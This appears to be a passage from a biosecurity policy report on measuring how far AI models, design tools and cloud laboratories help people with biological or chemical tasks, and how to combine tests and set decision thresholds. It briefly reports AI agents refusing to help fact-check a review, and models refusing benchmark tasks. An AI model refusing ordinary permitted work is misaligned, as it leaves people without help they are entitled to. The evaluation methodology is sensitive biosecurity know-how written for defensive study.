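Outsiders could find many of these problems if they knew exactly what the testers had done. Reed and colleagues compared the safety reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Seven of the 23 criteria were not met, even partially, by any of the three reports. None fully described how testers had elicited the model's capabilities, and none specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025.

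STREAM does not cover trials with people. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that published accounts of such trials often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for these trials. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to publish separate scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. Separate scores are useful because models in Zhang and colleagues' trial often did better alone than with a novice, so anyone who saw only the joint score would have underestimated them.

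Some secrecy is justified. The more realistic a test is, the more its questions resemble instructions, and publishing them also lets models learn the answers. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published at all, for commercial or security reasons. Tiered access, in which everyone sees the method and the scores but only vetted reviewers see the questions, is a reasonable compromise. STREAM allows for this by giving credit for omitted details if a third party vouches for them.

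The arrangement works only if the reviewers are independent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. AI companies' safeguards can also hinder checking. Turner tried to fact-check his review with a group of AI agents, but nearly every model refused because of the subject, so he finished the checking by hand.

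### When several tests must agree

One response to unreliable tests is to act only when several support the same conclusion, as Amazon does with its four capability criteria.

Suppose three independent tests each give a false alarm 5% of the time when the model is safe and miss 20% of real crossings. The combined error rates depend heavily on how many tests must be positive before we conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

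| Rule for sounding the alarm | False alarms when there is no crossing | Real crossings missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test, used alone | 5% | 20% |
| All three positive | 0.01% | 49% |
| At least two of three positive | 0.7% | 10% |
| Any one of three positive | 14% | 0.8% |

Requiring all three tests to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses about half of real crossings, because there is no alarm if even one test misses the crossing. With four tests, the same rule would miss 59%. Requiring two out of three gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed crossings than a single test. Real tests often share participants, graders or questions, so their errors tend to coincide and the rules differ less than they do in the table.

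Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on "convergent evidence" from studies with different designs. This is sensible as long as the results are not all required to agree. If a written test, a laboratory trial and an expert panel measure different things, a strong positive result from one may reveal a danger that the other two could not have detected.

### How sure is sure enough?

When Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards as a precaution, they did not say how small the chance that a model has crossed the threshold must be before a developer can do without safeguards. Decision theory offers a way to choose that number.

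Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of restricting it needlessly, and *M* the harm from failing to restrict it when restriction was needed. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only if there was no crossing. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

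*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off for acting is a 50% probability that the threshold has been crossed. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. SecureBio says that a miss is far worse than a false alarm in this field, but it doesn't suggest a ratio.

With a cut-off that low, a reassuring result from a weak test is not enough. Suppose experts put the chance that the threshold has been crossed at 10% before testing, and the test gives false alarms 5% of the time. The table shows the chance that it has been crossed even though the test found nothing.

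| Chance that the test detects a real crossing | Chance of a crossing after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 36% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

A test with the laboratory trial's power to detect a doubling leaves the probability well above 2%, so the safeguards should stay. Even the conventional 80% power is not quite enough to justify removing them. Under this rule, the case for keeping cheap safeguards is stronger when a test can rule out less, which explains how Epoch AI could find that benchmarks provide little evidence about real risk and still judge companies' precautions largely justified.

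### Can this rule justify any restriction?

Critics can object that the rule would justify too many restrictions, because anyone who wants one can describe a worse catastrophe. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, a model should be restricted whenever the probability that it has crossed the threshold is above one in a million. No test could ever bring the probability below that, so every model would have to be restricted forever, and so would much of ordinary biology.

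*M* should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If people could easily switch to another model, a filter might prevent only a tenth of the harm. The ratio of *M* to *F* would then fall from 50 to 5, and the cut-off would rise from 2% to about 17%. *F* should include all the losses from a false alarm, such as delayed medical research. Suppose that halting a release causes 100 times as much loss as filtering it, and both would prevent the same harm. The cut-off would be 2% for the filter and 67% for the halt. The rule therefore tends to favour targeted measures with small losses early, and drastic ones only when the evidence is strong.

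The Federation of American Scientists notes that waiting for definitive evidence before acting may itself be risky. Laboratory trials are so slow that proof about any particular model will usually come too late to affect its release.

The objection still matters when nobody can estimate *p*, the chance that the threshold has been crossed. If reasonable experts put it anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, a 2% cut-off doesn't determine whether to impose a restriction, and officials can pick whichever estimate suits them. A company or government can limit this by publishing its cost estimates before the test results arrive and by giving each restriction an expiry date. Supporters who wanted to renew a restriction would then have to estimate *p* again using any new evidence.

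## Why is a combination harder to measure than a single technology?

Ten technologies can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Each technology can be in or out of a group, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible groups. Excluding the 11 that contain one technology or none leaves 1,013 combinations. An eleventh technology would raise the total to 2,036.

Even this count is too low, because such a list treats "biological design tools" as one technology, and RAND's European arm found 1,131 of them. Pairing each tool with each of five language models gives 5,655 combinations. Laboratory trials with human participants are too slow and expensive to run for every combination.

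### Four groups instead of two

A trial of one technology needs two groups of people, one with it and one without. To measure how technologies A and B interact, researchers need four groups, which have neither, only A, only B, or both. Suppose these shares of each group finish a harmless task:

| | Without A | With A |
|---|---|---|
| Without B | 6% | 12% |
| With B | 12% | 24% |

A adds 6 percentage points for people without B and 12 points for people with it. The main effect of A is the average of the two, 9 points. The interaction effect is the difference between them, 6 points. (On a ratio scale there is none, because A doubles the share in both rows.)

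The interaction is harder to estimate because it depends on comparisons between smaller groups. Suppose *N* people are split evenly into four groups, and individual results have a standard deviation of *σ*. The average of *n* people's results has a standard error, or typical chance error, of *σ*/√*n*. When researchers add or subtract independent averages, the squares of the standard errors add up.

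The main effect compares one half of the participants with the other half, so its standard error is

√(*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*.

The interaction combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants, so its standard error is

√(4 × *σ*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*N*.

The standard error of an interaction between two technologies is twice as large as that of the main effect of one. Halving a standard error takes four times as many participants, so researchers need four times as many to detect an interaction as large as the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, they need 16 times as many.

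*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), which sets out this derivation, also calculates what happens if researchers don't enlarge the trial. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large as that effect. If the estimate of the interaction is statistically significant, it will on average exaggerate the true interaction more than threefold.

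In the example, a trial would need about 440 people to detect the main effect with 80% power, but nearly 4,000 to detect the interaction. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153. Adding a third technology makes the interaction even harder to detect, because the trial then needs eight groups and the standard error of the three-way interaction is four times that of a main effect.

However, the figure of 16 depends on the interaction being small. Suppose A and B are each useless alone, so that 6% finish with neither, 6% with only one and 24% with both. The main effect of A is still 9 points, but the interaction is now 18 points, and about 340 people are enough to detect either effect. Threat chains tend to produce this pattern when the two technologies make different steps easier. In the earlier four-step example, the interaction was nearly twice the main effect.

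A regulator may not need to measure the interaction. In both examples, 6% finish with neither technology and 24% with both, and a trial of those two groups alone would need only about 116 people. That trial would show whether the combination is dangerous, but not which technology to restrict or whether one alone would have been enough. It makes sense to run the small trial first and add the other two groups only if the result is worrying.

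### Crossing a threshold with an unchanged model

A trial measures what people can do with a model and whatever else is available to them at the time. Suppose a process has three steps, and someone using a particular model has chances of success of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The overall chance is 0.5%, below a threshold of 1%. A year later, somebody releases a free design tool that raises the chance of success at the second step to 0.4. The overall chance is now 2%, although the model hasn't changed and would score the same if its developer repeated the written tests.

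A fall in prices can have a similar effect, even if no person or tool becomes more capable. Someone who can afford four attempts at a procedure that works one time in ten has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If a laboratory service cuts its price by three-quarters, the same money buys 16 attempts and the chance rises to 81%.

Developers who test a model only before its release will miss both kinds of change. They should also retest when a new tool eases a step that people found hard in the last trial, or when laboratory work becomes much cheaper or more reliable.

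Horizon scans can help developers decide when to retest a model. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that the gap between AI's abilities at a computer and physical laboratory work was still a significant constraint. If a later scan found otherwise, developers would have reason to doubt old test results, even for models that had not changed.

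Scans can miss things, so each result also needs an expiry date. Suppose 3% of people finish a harmless task with the tools now available, the danger level is 10%, and the share has been doubling every eight months. At that rate, it will reach 10% in about 14 months. A new trial that takes six months should start within eight months so that it finishes before then. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the 153-person trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and recommends repeating such studies regularly.

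### What most studies leave out

In the largest trials, Hong et al., Zhang et al. and Gupta et al. varied access to only one technology, language models. Gupta et al. also treated the four weapon classes separately. Chin's theoretical model of CBRN misuse likewise includes only one AI model.

These trials fill in only the top row of the two-by-two table, and researchers can't safely fill in the bottom row with results from other studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer work and laboratories. Multiplying the gain from Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks by the gain from Hong and colleagues' laboratory tasks would produce a number that described no actual group of people. The review recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.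 If several studies did this with similar participants, their results would be easier to combine.

Each organisation also sees only its own part of the combination. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers can monitor how their models use biological tools but not the wider range of tools in circulation, and concludes that no single body can manage the combined risk. The developer of a free tool may not know who has downloaded it, and a laboratory that receives an order does not see the conversation with an AI model that led to it.

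The parts may also be in different countries. According to research described in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one jurisdiction and have robots carry it out at a commercial cloud laboratory in another. The research includes a proposal for customer checks and a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modelled on self-regulation by gene synthesis companies. A consortium could help laboratories compare suspicious orders, but it would still need information from AI developers and toolmakers.

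### Studies that pair AI with other tools

Researchers have started to test language models together with design tools and laboratory robots. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a protein design task that required specialised tools. They divided the task into eight steps and tested each model ten times on each.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to complete every step perfectly at least once. Its average success rate across the steps was 71%, but multiplying the eight rates gives a 2.7% chance of completing the whole job. That figure is very rough, because on two steps the model succeeded three times out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because Cai and colleagues installed the tools beforehand and supplied the correct results of earlier steps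 where a model needed them.

They warn that tests built around particular tools will soon be out of date, and recommend focusing on more general abilities. Testers could also add the latest tools each year while keeping one old set for comparison, to tell whether a higher score came from the model or the tools.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models at RAND. Many scored close to 80% when asked which tool performed a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose a tool based on a realistic design goal. Most could not operate the tools with perfect consistency, and their reliability depended on the protein involved.

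For one tool, Lee and colleagues used a harmless fluorescent protein and a viral protein. The data for the fluorescent protein were in one place, and the tool came with a tutorial about it, while the data for the viral protein were spread across two databases. A harmless substitute task can therefore be easier than the real one just because it is better documented. Testers should match the two tasks on the quality of documentation as well as scientific difficulty.

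Liu and colleagues ran the most physical of these tests, a small experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA from a commercial kit. All three attempts worked, a better record than the model had in simulation. They think this was because a human assistant kept sending back error messages until the code ran, whereas the model did not always check its own work in the simulator. So a simulation can underestimate what a combination that includes a person can do. But three successes are limited evidence, since a process that works 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time.

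None of these studies included all four groups. *DRYLAB-Bench* came closer by trying to separate the effect of design tools from that of having more time to revise. Scores rose by 0.048 after one round with tools and by another 0.068 after further rounds. The benchmark also tested models over the same number of rounds without tools, but those results were too noisy to show how much of the gain came from revision alone.

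Refusals make joint tests even harder. Seven of the 15 models in Cai and colleagues' study refused every task. Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain in *DRYLAB-Bench*, but it refused 87 of 90 requests, so that gain depends on very few answers. Refusals suggest that the safeguards work, but they leave outsiders with little evidence about what some of the strongest models could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. Only the developer of a private model can supply a version that doesn't refuse.

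### How to choose what to test

Instead of starting with pairs, testers could give one group all ten technologies and ask them to complete a harmless task. If hardly anyone succeeds, smaller combinations probably won't work either, so a single trial has covered most of the 1,013 possible combinations. If many people succeed, testing ten more groups, each missing a different technology, would show which ones matter.

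This shortcut can fail when two tools do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing and so both look unimportant. It can also fail because extra tools can lower performance. Two of the 15 models in *DRYLAB-Bench* scored slightly lower with tools than without them.

A fault tree works better when some tools can replace each other. This diagram starts with an outcome and traces back through everything that would have to happen first, using the AND-gates and OR-gates described earlier. Suppose a task has three obstacles. Of the ten technologies, two can each remove the first obstacle, one can remove the second, two can each remove the third, and the other five remove none. Any combination that works must then contain at least one of only 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 sets of three technologies, so testers can start with those.

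This amounts to screening combinations by the bottlenecks they remove. Lee and colleagues used a simple version of this screen to choose their tools. They left out tools that only display or annotate existing biological data, because these do little to reduce the main obstacles to developing a new weapon. They focused instead on tools that predict or generate designs.

The method depends on the quality of its list of obstacles, and it can miss routes that nobody has thought of. It also works poorly when a tool only partly reduces the difficulty of a step. And one language model may help with several branches of the tree, in which case the branches' chances of success are not independent.

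Experts can help to estimate these chances, but they are less good at thinking of combinations themselves. Dwyer and Brough's specialists named no groups of three or more technologies, and they found abstract discussion difficult without clear limits on the question. It would be better to show experts a combination from a fault tree and ask what share of people would finish a harmless task with neither technology, with each one alone, and with both. Researchers can then calculate the interaction by subtraction and later check the experts' answers in a trial. Forecasters greatly overestimated the effect of AI alone in the laboratory trial, so large errors are likely.

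Scenario models can easily produce a result for every group. In the fastest scenario of Allison and Herzog's nuclear model, extra detection prevents 0.01 undetected attempts if states ignore the opportunity to hide, but 0.54 if they respond to it. This large interaction comes from the equations that Allison and Herzog chose. Such models are more useful for finding out which assumptions to test than for estimating how dangerous a combination is.

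For the few combinations that remain, the best evidence would come from a trial that used all the parts together. Novices could try to design a brighter version of a harmless fluorescent protein, produce it and show that it glows. One group would have a language model, a design tool and a remote laboratory service, while the other would have only the internet and an ordinary laboratory. The result would be easy to measure and would not depend on experts' ratings of a plan.

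An AI developer, a toolmaker and a laboratory would have to cooperate on the trial, which fits the call by experts at RAND's Paris workshop for measurement across institutions. The trial would probably overestimate the danger in one respect, because a laboratory that accepts a harmless order might refuse a suspicious one. To estimate the size of this effect, researchers could separately send the laboratory's screening staff a mix of ordinary orders and harmless orders marked as suspicious, and count how many of each they stopped.
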